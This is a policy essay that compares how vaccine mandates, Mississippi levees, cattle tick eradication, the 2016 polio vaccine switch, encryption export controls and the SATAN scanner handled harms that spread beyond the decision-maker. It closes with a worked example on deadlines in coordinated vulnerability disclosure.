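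Ma (2024) notes in *Vaccination Equilibrium* that their model does not include imperfect vaccines. If vaccinated people can still fall ill, other people's refusal harms them too, so some people do lose from free choice. The argument also assumes that people judge their own risks correctly, and it treats a parent's decision as the child's. Amann and Alyousuf consider people whose health makes both infection and vaccination unsafe, and who therefore depend critically on others being vaccinated. A sensible mandate would exempt these people, while free choice leaves them exposed to infection.

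Ma also points out that a mandate backed by a penalty can lead to the best coverage, just as a subsidy can. A fine of the right size works as a price, which people with very strong reasons to refuse will pay while everyone else gets vaccinated. Jacobson's single fine of five dollars came close to this. England's fines did not, because a family that kept refusing could be prosecuted repeatedly. An exemption that takes some effort to get, like the one in the 1898 act, can also separate people by how strongly they object, though it favours those with free time and confidence in front of a magistrate.

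A mandate for one group can also reduce vaccination in another. Sadique (2006) calls this crowding out in *Individual freedom versus collective responsibility*. If schools require vaccination, there is less disease around, so parents of younger children have less reason to vaccinate them promptly. This is the same incentive problem as in the vaccination game, and it may explain the relatively low vaccination rate of American preschool children.

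### What modern mandates achieved

California stopped accepting personal and religious objections to school vaccines in 2016. Nyathi and colleagues (2019) compared the state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the law. Coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine rose by 3.3 percentage points more in California than in the synthetic control. Non-medical exemptions fell by 2.4 points, but medical exemptions rose by 0.4, which suggests that some parents found a doctor willing to grant one. California had also begun to admit fewer children whose vaccinations were incomplete, so the law may not explain the whole increase in coverage.

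Italy raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten in 2017. Unvaccinated children could no longer attend nursery, and parents of older unvaccinated children faced fines. The share of children who had received a measles vaccine by the age of two rose from 87% in 2016 to 94% in 2019. France went from three compulsory vaccines to eleven for children born from 2018. Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues (2019) found that the share of infants who had begun the combined vaccine against six diseases rose from 93% to 99%, while the share with a first dose against meningitis C rose from 39% to 76%. But France had only started recommending that early meningitis dose in 2017, so uptake would probably have risen even without a mandate. Neither country had a comparison group that kept the old rules.

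These laws probably raised coverage, but it is harder to show how much disease they prevented. Italy had about 5,000 measles cases in 2017 and about 1,600 in 2019. The law may have contributed to that fall, but measles comes in waves, and the 2017 outbreak itself left thousands of people immune and frightened many parents. California has had too few cases to show a clear effect. *Mandating vaccination with unknown indirect effects* explains that, more generally, a trial can show how well a vaccine protects the people who take it, but not how much disease there would be at a different level of coverage. Researchers have to estimate that with a model.

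Covid certificates, which people needed to enter places such as restaurants, raise the same problem. Mills and Rüttenauer (2022) used synthetic controls to study six countries. In France, they estimated about 128,000 extra doses per million people, including doses given after the rule was announced but before it took effect. They found no detectable effect in Germany, where uptake was already average. Oliu-Barton and colleagues (2022) used a different method and estimated that certificates raised vaccination by 13 percentage points in France, 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany. The disagreement about Germany shows how much the results depend on the estimate of how many people would have got vaccinated anyway.

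Oliu-Barton and colleagues also calculated that the certificates prevented about 4,000 deaths in France by the end of 2021. They got this figure by combining their estimate of extra vaccinations with a model of deaths, so it is less certain than the vaccination estimate alone. Some of the extra doses may also have gone to people who would have been vaccinated a few months later anyway.

Making one vaccination compulsory can anger people and reduce uptake of voluntary ones, an effect missed by studies that measure only the compulsory vaccine. Betsch and Böhm (2016) gave participants two vaccination decisions in a laboratory game. When the first vaccination was compulsory, people who already disliked vaccination became angrier, and their uptake of the second, voluntary one fell by 39%. Rains and Richards (2024) compared US states that had imposed Covid vaccine mandates with states that had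 banned them. They found no difference in initial Covid vaccination, but later uptake of boosters and flu vaccines was lower in the states with mandates. The experiment involved no real vaccines, and the states chose their own policies, so the size of the backlash remains uncertain.

### When the centre loses trust

In the United States, the federal government recommends vaccines, while states decide which ones to require for school. States and doctors long used the federal schedule as a common reference. In June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advised on it. New guidance then cut the number of vaccines recommended for children from 17 to 11 (Sexton, 2026, *Did school vaccines just become a campaign issue in Florida?*). Medical organisations challenged the changes in court.

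Several states had already begun to move away from federal vaccine advice. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint advice, and some north-eastern states formed a similar group. Other states turned to the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule. Because the federal government had never had the power to require school vaccines, these states could keep their own mandates when they stopped trusting its advice. A more centralised system would have made that much harder. But parents now get conflicting advice from different official bodies, and some may conclude that none of them is reliable.

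Florida moved the other way in September 2025, when Ladapo announced that the state would work to end every vaccine mandate. When a television interviewer asked whether the state had estimated how many extra cases would follow, he answered "Absolutely not" and called it an issue of parents' rights, according to WLRN's *Florida's plan to end vaccine mandates hits a road bump* (2026). That position is consistent for someone who thinks compulsion is wrong whatever its results, but it leaves out the children who can't be vaccinated, whose interests are the main reason for the mandates.

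Florida's surgeon general could not end the state's school vaccine mandates alone. State law requires the vaccines against measles, polio and several other diseases, so only the legislature can remove those requirements (WLRN, *Florida's surgeon general wanted to repeal vaccine mandates*, 2026). Health department rules require vaccines against four more: hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. No legislator filed a bill for full repeal in 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions but still seeks to end four requirements*. A bill to widen exemptions passed the state senate but failed in the house, whose Republican speaker said he was worried about children in school without vaccines that had worked for decades. Public opinion may also have mattered, since a national poll cited by KFF Health News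 found that 81% of parents supported school requirements.

In August 2026, the department dropped its own attempt to widen exemptions but continued with its plan to remove the four vaccine mandates it controlled. It called a public meeting for 8 October. On 23 October, Pedersen (2026) reported in *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* that the plan was on hold after a legal petition. All the mandates therefore remained in force more than a year after Ladapo's announcement.

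Even so, the share of Florida kindergarteners with all their required vaccines fell from 93.3% in 2020 to 88.9% in the 2025–26 school year, so the share without them rose by about two-thirds. That drop is larger than the gain California made by tightening its law, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Florida had 155 measles cases in 2026 by early August, compared with seven in all of 2025. Florida's politics can't be the whole explanation, because cases also surged nationally and coverage had been falling for years before Ladapo's announcement. But local pediatricians told WLRN that parents were confused and more hesitant than before.

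Florida's parents can still use a religious exemption or homeschool their children, so the mandate depends on most of them being willing to comply. In Leicester in the 1880s, stricter enforcement could not make up for the loss of that willingness. Enforcement might work better in Florida, where a school can turn a child away, but the officials who would have to enforce the rules are trying to repeal some of them.

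## Who should decide when protection in one place changes the risk in another?

A child who catches measles in Florida can start an outbreak in Georgia, whose legislature has no say over Florida's school vaccination rules. Floodwater, cattle ticks and polioviruses also cross borders. In those three cases, a larger authority eventually took over decisions that districts, farmers and countries had made for themselves, and the results varied widely.

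### Levees on the Mississippi

When a river without levees floods, it spreads over the flat land beside it, and the water drains back slowly. A levee keeps that water in the river. This raises the river beside the levee and upstream of it, and the flood reaches places downstream sooner and at a higher level. In the simplest formula for a wide river, depth is proportional to the flow per metre of width raised to the power of 3/5, so if levees halve the width that carries a flood, the water gets about 50% deeper. The real rise is usually smaller, because shallow water on a flood plain moves slowly and carries less flow per metre of width than the main channel.

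Towns that face each other across a river also have a reason to build their levees higher than each other's. When the levee on one bank breaks, the river drops and the other bank is usually safe. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a flood too big for either levee, even if both were a foot higher, and the town that floods loses 100. If the levees are equally high, each town is equally likely to flood, so its expected loss is 20. If only one town raises its levee by a foot, at a cost of 10, any such flood will hit the other town. The table gives a town's expected loss, including what it spends on its levee.

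| | Other town does nothing | Other town raises its levee |
|---|---|---|
| Town does nothing | 20 | 40 |
| Town raises its levee | 10 | 30 |

Raising its levee reduces a town's losses by 10 whatever the other town does, so both towns raise their levees, and each loses 30 instead of the 20 it would have lost if neither had.

Local levee boards on the lower Mississippi built under these incentives for much of the nineteenth century. During high water they sent armed men on patrol, partly because people from the opposite bank might cross at night and cut the levees. Two towns could agree to stop building, since neither can raise a levee in secret, but on the lower Mississippi dozens of boards in several states would have had to agree.

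In 1879, Congress set up the Mississippi River Commission to plan for the whole river. Its common standards for levees gave neighbours less reason to build higher levees than each other. But the Commission and the army's engineers also settled on a policy known as "levees only". They thought that a river confined between levees would flow faster and scour its bed deep enough to carry its own floods without reservoirs or outlets. They also closed some of the river's natural outlets. Fast water does scour a river bed, but nowhere near enough to carry the largest floods. The engineer Charles Ellet had warned the federal government in 1852 that levees were making floods higher, and had recommended reservoirs and outlets.

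In 1926, the head of the army's engineers reported that the levees were ready to prevent destructive floods. The following spring, the river broke through in more than a hundred places, covered about 70,000 square kilometres and drove more than 600,000 people from their homes.

Central control had spread one mistake along the whole valley, but local boards would probably not have done better. An outlet protects everyone downstream by flooding somebody's land, and no board would have offered its own land. Only an authority over the whole river could have adopted the better policy of using outlets.

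During the 1927 Mississippi flood, New Orleans was powerful enough to decide for its neighbours. Its bankers persuaded Louisiana's governor to let engineers dynamite the levee at Caernarvon, below the city, to lower the river. The water ruined two rural parishes, where about 10,000 people lost their homes. Most of them received little of the compensation the city had promised. Levees upstream soon broke and lowered the river anyway, so the explosion was probably unnecessary.

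In 1928, Congress stopped relying on levees alone for flood control. Its new plan added floodways, areas that engineers can flood on purpose to lower the river. In May 2011, the Army Corps of Engineers opened one in Missouri by blowing up a levee, flooding about 130,000 acres of farmland and around 100 homes, partly to save Cairo, Illinois, a town of about 2,800 people. Missouri sued to stop the Corps and lost. Missouri would surely have kept the levee if the decision had been its own, because the floodwater would cover Missouri farmland to protect a town in another state. But the federal government had bought the right to flood most of the land decades earlier, so the owners had at least been paid something for the risk.

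Jaeger and Moore estimate that farmland in the counties protected by the 1928 project is worth up to $280 million more than in comparison counties, a difference of 45%. Part of the difference comes from land that nobody could farm before the project. The estimate may overstate the region's gain, because any water the levees sent into the comparison counties would have lowered land values there and widened the difference.

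*Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2025) uses repeated sales of the same homes to estimate how levees built by the Army Corps of Engineers affected home prices. Prices rose by 3–4% in the areas the levees protected and fell by 1–5% in nearby areas, where the levees had increased flood risk. If the loss is 1%, homeowners as a group gain unless the nearby homes are worth at least three times as much in total as the protected ones. If the loss is 5%, the gain disappears once the nearby homes are worth 60–80% as much. The losses also took a larger share from poorer households.

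House prices only reflect risks that buyers know about, so the true harm outside the levees could be larger. The harm is also hard to measure. An earlier version of the work, Bradt and Aldy (2023), put the loss at no more than 1.1% and found that the levees seemed to have cost more than they were worth. Federal taxpayers paid much of the bill, so a town could ask for a levee without paying most of its cost or suffering any of the damage next door. Central funding can therefore make the problem worse if the funder ignores the harm to neighbours.

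### Cattle ticks in the American South

Texas fever is a blood disease that ticks spread among cattle. Southern cattle usually caught it as calves, when it is mild, and became immune. Northern cattle had no immunity, and many died after southern herds passed through. So from about 1890, a federal quarantine barred southern cattle from the north for most of each year unless they were going straight to slaughter.

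An owner could get rid of the ticks by driving his cattle through a vat of arsenic solution every two weeks. Ticks in the pasture then died on a treated cow or starved, which could take most of a year. One stray cow from an undipped herd could bring the ticks back, and in much of the South cattle roamed unfenced land. If the ticks did come back, a clean herd was in more danger than before, because its calves had grown up without becoming immune.

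Suppose a farmer has four neighbours, and each one who doesn't dip their livestock against ticks has a 50% chance of reinfesting his farm in a given year. Dipping costs the farmer 10, and a year without ticks is worth 30. If he dips and none of his neighbours do, he has a 6% chance of staying free of ticks, which is worth about 2. If three of them also dip, the chance is 50%, which is worth 15. So he'll dip only if at least three of his neighbours do. Airlines that received each other's unscreened luggage had the same problem, and a temporary push to screen luggage might have been enough to solve it.

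But farmers differed in how much they had to gain. A poor farmer whose cattle were already immune, and who sold them locally, might value a year without ticks at only 5. He would refuse to dip even if everybody around him did, which would save him 5 but cost each of his four neighbours 15.

The eradication programme began in 1906, with the federal government sharing the costs with 14 southern states and California, according to the USDA National Agricultural Library's *Texas Cattle Fever*. Federal officials could control trade between states but had no power to make farmers dip their cattle. At first, counties decided whether to take part. Once a county was free of ticks, the federal government lifted its quarantine and every owner there could sell cattle freely in the north. No owner could get the quarantine lifted alone, so ranchers who wanted northern buyers had a strong reason to recruit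 their neighbours.

Letting each county decide whether to require dipping failed along county borders, because ticks kept coming back from counties that had refused. From the mid-1910s, state legislatures made dipping compulsory statewide. Small farmers had to round up their cattle from the woods every two weeks and walk them to the vat, where some cattle were hurt or swallowed arsenic. The benefit to the farmers was access to a market that many of them never used.

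Some of them blew up the vats. Energy Skeptic's *The fever on the farm*, a repost of a book review, describes riots that were in their thirteenth year by 1922. A man had recently shot two federal officials, killing one, and the local grand jury refused to indict him. As in Leicester, enforcing a law made elsewhere depended on local people.

Even so, the programme worked. By 1943, the only American cattle still at risk were in a strip of south Texas along the Mexican border. That strip is still under quarantine. Inspectors check all livestock there every year, according to APHIS's *Cattle Fever Ticks*, but the ticks also live on deer and antelope, which nobody can round up for dipping. The Agricultural and Food Policy Center's *Economic Impact of Expanded Fever Tick* estimated that even a fairly small outbreak in Texas outside the quarantined strip would cost $123 million in its first year.

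*Arresting Contagion* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2015), a history of American efforts to control animal diseases, argues that government intervention was an essential force for good. A reviewer thought the book verged on hagiography of the federal bureau that ran the eradication programme, but the book seems right about the total gains. Gray, a tick epidemiologist at the US Department of Agriculture, reports benefits of 140 dollars for every dollar spent on eradication. The department ran the programme and so had reason to overstate the benefits, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, each dollar spent would have returned 14 dollars.

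These totals don't show who bore the losses. With returns that high, the programme could have afforded to pay small farmers for their time and injured animals, which might have prevented some of the violence. In a campaign against bovine tuberculosis that began in 1917, the federal government had about 4 million cattle slaughtered and partly compensated the owners. In *An Impossible Undertaking*, Olmstead and Rhode call that campaign a spectacular success and examine how its incentives got owners to take part.

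### The 2016 polio vaccine switch

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus that multiplies in a child's gut and can spread to other people. A vaccinated child can therefore immunise playmates who never received the vaccine. But where few people are immune, the virus can keep spreading and mutate until it paralyses people as wild polio does. Very rarely, the vaccine also paralyses the child who receives it. The injected vaccine is made of killed virus, so it carries neither risk. It protects people from paralysis but does much less to stop them from spreading the virus.

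Poliovirus has three types, and the oral vaccine used in routine programmes contained all three. Nobody has found wild type 2 since 1999, so the vaccine has caused every case of type 2 polio since then. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports 686 people paralysed since 2006 by vaccine viruses that had mutated and spread, with type 2 causing more than 97% of these cases. Removing type 2 from the vaccine looked like an easy way to prevent them.

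No country could safely stop using the type 2 oral polio vaccine alone unless the injected vaccine protected its children well. *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation* explains that immunity to type 2 falls after withdrawal because babies born later aren't exposed to the live virus. If a neighbouring country kept using the old vaccine, travellers could carry its type 2 virus to these unprotected children. Countries therefore had to stop at almost the same time, while most of their children were still immune.

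The World Health Organization's (WHO) expert committee on vaccines recommended the switch, and WHO's member states endorsed it in 2015. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation, managed it. Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories moved to a vaccine with only types 1 and 3. About 2 billion doses of the old vaccine had been used each year, according to *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*.

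At first the withdrawal seemed to have worked. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* reports that the share of sewage samples containing the type 2 vaccine virus fell from 71% to 13% within two months. Roland Sutter, who worked on the policy at WHO, called it a major achievement (Sutter, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*). But by August 2017, five outbreaks had begun in places with low vaccination coverage.

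Sutter later co-wrote *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which reached a very different verdict, that "the switch was a failure". In eight years, mutated type 2 virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. The table gives the paper's counts for the period before the switch and five of the years after it.

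| Period | Cases of paralysis from mutated type 2 vaccine virus | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 to April 2016 | 318 | 15 |
| May 2018 to April 2019 | 84 | 7 |
| May 2019 to April 2020 | 544 | 21 |
| May 2020 to April 2021 | more than 1,000 | 24 |
| May 2021 to April 2022 | 758 | 20 |
| May 2022 to April 2023 | 601 | 20 |

After the switch, the yearly average rose about eightfold, from 50 cases to just over 400. Molodecky and Sutter describe a tenfold increase, but the period before the switch was shorter than the period after it. The switch also prevented some paralysis that these counts leave out. The old vaccine directly paralysed 200 to 400 people a year, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38% of such cases to type 2, so the switch may have spared 600 to 1,200 people over eight years. If outbreaks had otherwise continued at their earlier rate, the switch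 still left at least 1,700 more people paralysed than the old vaccine would have. That is a big assumption, because vaccination campaigns were already becoming less frequent and outbreaks might have grown even without it.

### What the planners got wrong

The planners expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer in each year after that. This forecast was fairly accurate for outbreaks that began with vaccine given before the switch. The planners' serious error was assuming that countries would stop each outbreak quickly. Pakistan and Syria did, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not.

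The best tool for stopping an outbreak was an oral vaccine containing live type 2 virus, so campaigns that failed to stop one outbreak led to more. Where a campaign reached too few children, the vaccine virus could spread among the rest and mutate again. Of the 26 separate type 2 viruses that emerged in the Congo after the switch, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. One that emerged in Nigeria in 2020 caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries, so a poor campaign in one country endangered children in many others.

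The planners also went ahead without meeting all the conditions they had set. They wanted every country to offer at least one dose of the injected vaccine first, but they had secured only about half the supply they needed. The emergency stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine held 519 million doses, not the 750 million in the original plan. WHO (2015) also required at least six months without a persistent type 2 outbreak. As far as anyone knew, the world had met this condition in time for the decision, but mutated viruses were spreading undetected in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines. The one in the Philippines had probably emerged in March 2014, and nobody found it until June 2019.

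Much of the information the planners lacked was local. National estimates of immunity were too high and hid districts where many children had no protection. The people who knew about such problems could not always get headquarters to act. *The world nearly beat polio*, an Associated Press investigation published by PBS, describes internal reports from Afghanistan and Pakistan in which local workers told senior managers about falsified vaccination records as early as 2017.

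The centre also had to ration the injected vaccine, and gave priority to countries with a history of outbreaks. Angola and Ghana had no such history, so they waited until 2018. Angola then had 141 cases in less than a year. Egypt, where more than 95% of children received their routine vaccines, later found type 2 virus in sewage across the country but had no cases of paralysis.

GPEI accepts that it fell short in reducing the risks, but says it based the original decision on the best evidence available. Molodecky and Sutter likewise put most of the blame on poor responses to outbreaks, and on leaders who didn't recognise how serious the problem had become. Their judgement deserves some caution because they were not complete outsiders. Sutter had been responsible for the withdrawal policy at WHO, Molodecky had estimated immunity in preparation for it, and a GPEI partner paid for the evaluation.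 People in that position might find it easier to criticise how others carried out a decision than the decision itself. Still, they did call the policy a failure, and their report lists the unmet conditions in detail.

Type 2 cases have fallen far below their peak, but outbreaks continue. Of 183 poliovirus detections in WHO's African region from January to July 2026, 133 were mutated type 2 vaccine virus, according to Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*.

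### Why the tick programme recovered from its mistakes

The earlier test weighs effects on neighbours against local differences and errors by the central authority. In all three cases, the effects on neighbours were large enough to justify some central control. The cases differed more in how soon the central authority could discover an error and whether it could correct it.

The tick programme cleared ticks from one group of counties at a time. If ticks came back, officials knew within a year or so and could start again, and a failure in Georgia did not undo the work in Virginia. Levees, by contrast, got a full test only when a very large flood came. After each smaller flood, engineers could conclude that the levees had been too low and build them higher without questioning the policy.

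The polio switch had no such gradual start, and GPEI had also made it very hard to reverse. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk, and strict rules on handling the virus made it harder to start again. As the stockpile ran low, outbreak campaigns covered areas that were too small. Cases rose more than sixfold between the third and fourth years, but countries used about 110 million emergency doses in each year. The plan didn't define failure or set a date for a formal review, so nobody was obliged to reconsider the switch when cases surged.

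GPEI still intends to withdraw the vaccine against types 1 and 3. A similar mistake would do more harm, since type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2. Molodecky and Sutter recommend that GPEI keep manufacturers producing the vaccine for at least five years after withdrawal, review progress every three months and ask a separate group of critics to prepare a backup plan. They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific.

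A phased withdrawal loses some of the protection of stopping together, because regions that stop first could import vaccine virus from the others. That risk is tolerable where most children get the injected vaccine. The United States has used only the injected vaccine since 2000, while much of the world kept using the oral one. The country has had one case of paralysis from mutated type 2 virus since the switch.

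Letting each country choose its own date for stopping the oral vaccine would be riskier, since one that stopped too early could start outbreaks among its neighbours. Requiring every country to agree that it was ready would let any one of them delay the rest. A central body would still have to set the order, but it could wait for results from one region before moving to the next. Molodecky and Sutter think that meeting their conditions will take at least five years. If the old rates still hold, the oral vaccine will directly paralyse roughly 120 to 250 people each year during that time.

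## How were release decisions made for encryption and security-testing software?

People have been arguing about the release of encryption and security-testing software since the 1970s. Like AI models, these programs can't be withdrawn by asking manufacturers to stop making them, as the planners of the polio switch could do with a vaccine, because anyone who has a program can copy it for almost nothing. Attackers and defenders also often use the same program, and attackers adapt to what defenders do.

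### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can read it. Governments had most of the expertise until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a key.

US law classed encryption products as munitions. Americans could use any encryption at home, but a company needed the State Department's permission to export it. From 1992, companies could export ordinary software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so guessing a 56-bit key, then the usual commercial standard, took about 65,000 times as long as guessing a 40-bit key. In 1995, a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers.

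The government argued that strong encryption protected its users but could hide foreign armies and terrorists from American intelligence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, explains that the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government learn about new products from companies that applied for licences. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread anyway.

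Export controls did not keep criminals inside the United States from using encryption, so in 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Two agencies would each hold half of every key and release it only for a lawful wiretap. One defender, in a collection of 1994 quotations kept by Elon University, argued that escrow would make illegal wiretaps practically impossible because someone would have to certify that each one was authorized.

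Critics replied that a store of keys would attract thieves and that foreigners wouldn't buy telephones the US government could tap. Using the chip was also voluntary, so a careful criminal could buy something else. In May 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let people use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, call this flaw the final blow to Clipper. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow failed because of industry's warning about the growth of American technology companies. The second explanation fits the later years better, since the government kept proposing other forms of key escrow after Clipper failed.

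The National Research Council advised the government to try escrow on its own communications before promoting it to everyone else. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the worst problems the police faced. A trial would have given the government a reason to wait, because officials would have learned something in the meantime.

### PGP and the Bernstein case

In 1991, while officials were debating who should have strong encryption, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He feared that Congress was about to demand government access to encrypted messages. PGP appeared on the internet and soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years investigating Zimmermann and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which people overseas could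 buy and scan into a computer.

Zimmermann's decision was irreversible and affected people everywhere, two features that make the unilateralist's curse dangerous. But he was probably right. In 1996 a National Research Council committee that had heard the intelligence agencies' side concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Officials had often appealed to secret evidence, but thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearance, and they found that the main questions did not depend on that evidence.

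Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the constitution, and later that the licensing rules were unlawful. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had too little protection against delay or a wrongful refusal. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could do so.

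Companies had similar complaints. Officials had no deadline for deciding on an application to export a product on the munitions list, and a company couldn't appeal to a court. Officials sometimes refused to explain a decision because their reasons were classified. The National Research Council found that this uncertainty made companies stay well away from anything officials might reject. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether.

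### What the controls achieved

The controls slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Critics pointed to a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but separate encryption programs were less convenient than built-in encryption, so people used them less. Some foreign products were also badly designed, including a British one that accepted a single-character key.

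The size of the delay is much harder to estimate. Few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so much of the low use abroad may have come from a lack of interest. But Americans aren't a clean comparison group, because the controls affected them too. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal analysis of the dispute, says the export rules probably slowed the spread of encryption within the United States, and the FBI told the National Research Council that this may well have happened.

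Netscape sold a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys in shops, but the version it put on the internet had to meet US export rules on encryption because people abroad could download it. Most American users chose the download because it was more convenient, and got weaker encryption as a result.

The controls also left American businesses exposed overseas. The National Research Council describes a multinational company that had trouble getting permission to use strong encryption at an office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders copied documents and computer files there. The major powers designed their own encryption, which American export rules couldn't restrict, so the controls had the least effect on some of the targets that mattered most to intelligence agencies.

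The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually, starting with 56-bit products, to give security agencies time to develop other ways of collecting information. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and then loosened the limits on key length. In 1998, campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days, so even encryption at the relaxed limit was getting weak. In September 1999, the White House announced that it would lift almost all limits on retail products of any key length, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies still had to submit many products for a technical review, and some encryption controls remain today.

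Some effects of the controls continued after they ended. Many programs kept export-grade encryption so they could communicate with old software. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using it, and more than a quarter of the websites that offered encrypted connections still accepted it.

The security agencies' losses are mostly secret, but American courts publish figures on wiretaps. In 2014, judges authorised 3,554 wiretaps. Officials reported encountering encryption in 25 of them and being unable to read the messages in four. By 2020, officials were encountering encryption in several hundred wiretaps a year and could not read most of those messages. The police did lose access, but long after the relaxation, when popular messaging services began to encrypt everything by default. The figures leave out wiretaps that officials never requested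 because they expected encryption to make them useless.

Mike McConnell, who ran the National Security Agency when it was promoting Clipper, later changed his mind. In Roll Call's *Common Defense* (2015), he says police adapted to telephones by learning to tap them, and could adapt to encryption too. He had left government by then, so he no longer had to answer for a missed attack. Michael Rogers, who ran the agency in 2015, still wanted access to encrypted messages, but conceded to a Senate committee that creating it would give malicious actors more opportunities.

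### A scanner called SATAN

In 1993, the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote a paper advising administrators to test their computers by trying to break into them. Farmer had already done this at Sun Microsystems, where, with permission, he broke into the workstations of the chief executive and all but one of the 50 vice presidents. In the paper, he and Venema mentioned that they were working on a program to help, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. It would examine the computers on a network, list known weaknesses and explain how to fix them.

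*What SATAN Is* (1995), the developers' notice of 8 March, emphasised that the program would report problems without exploiting them. The press was more worried about who else would run it. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), Farmer recalls that one comment compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles" to people. His employer, Silicon Graphics, offered him several choices, including giving the program only to its customers, turning it into a product or not releasing it. He refused them all and lost his job.

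Farmer and Venema released SATAN to everyone on 5 April, four weeks after the notice. Defenders used some of that time to prepare. Two days before the release, CERT, a centre that helped victims of break-ins, published advice on which weaknesses to fix, and a government laboratory produced a free program that could detect a SATAN scan.

The predicted disaster didn't happen. CERT recorded 2,340 security incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, an increase of 3% in a year when the number of computers on the internet roughly doubled. Incidents had risen by 75% in 1994. These counts include only incidents that victims noticed and reported, so they could miss a modest rise in attacks, but they would probably have shown a wave of break-ins.

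SATAN gave attackers little they didn't already have. The Independent reported at the time that all the flaws SATAN checked for had been published before, although they were hard to find and collect. The advance notice may also have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the earlier publication.

Defenders didn't rush to use what they learned either. In late 1996, Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and judged that almost two-thirds had serious security problems, compared with about a third of a randomly chosen group. Newer scanners eventually replaced SATAN, and scanning became a routine part of network security.

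Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) compares this panic with the reaction to Claude Mythos, the model that wrote working exploits for Firefox. The comparison is reassuring about programs that collect known flaws, but much less so about a model that discovers new ones, since nobody has had a chance to fix those.

### Giving the vendor a deadline

Someone who finds a new flaw in a program has to decide whom to tell. In the 1980s, people who found flaws usually told only the vendor (the software's maker) or a small circle of experts. Vendors could then ignore the problem, because their customers didn't know about it. Frustrated researchers began to publish the full details immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. This warned users and embarrassed vendors, but it also gave attackers the details before a fix existed.

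Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two. The finder tells the vendor about the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing it, which normally holds even if the vendor hasn't finished a fix. CERT adopted a standard deadline of 45 days in 2000. Google's security team Project Zero has used 90 days since 2014. In 2021 it began waiting another 30 days to publish technical details if the vendor met the deadline, so that users had time to install the fix.

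An invented example shows why a deadline can work better than both secrecy and immediate publication. Suppose a repair costs a vendor 9,000 divided by the number of days it takes, because rushing is expensive. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it do 10 of damage a day. Publication raises the damage to 90 a day until the repair is ready. The vendor bears only a ninth of the damage, and its users bear the rest.

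| When the finder publishes | Day the repair is ready | Cost of repair | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| At once | 30 | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| After 10 days | 30 | 300 | 1,900 | 2,200 |
| After 30 days | 30 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| After 60 days | 60 | 150 | 600 | 750 |

In this example, a vendor facing no threat of publication takes three times as long as it should to fix the flaw, because most of the damage falls on other people. Immediate publication makes the vendor hurry, but it gives attackers a month to exploit the flaw. A 30-day deadline before publication makes the vendor work just as fast without the extra attacks. A deadline too short for the vendor to meet is worse than not publishing at all, while one that is somewhat too long does little harm.

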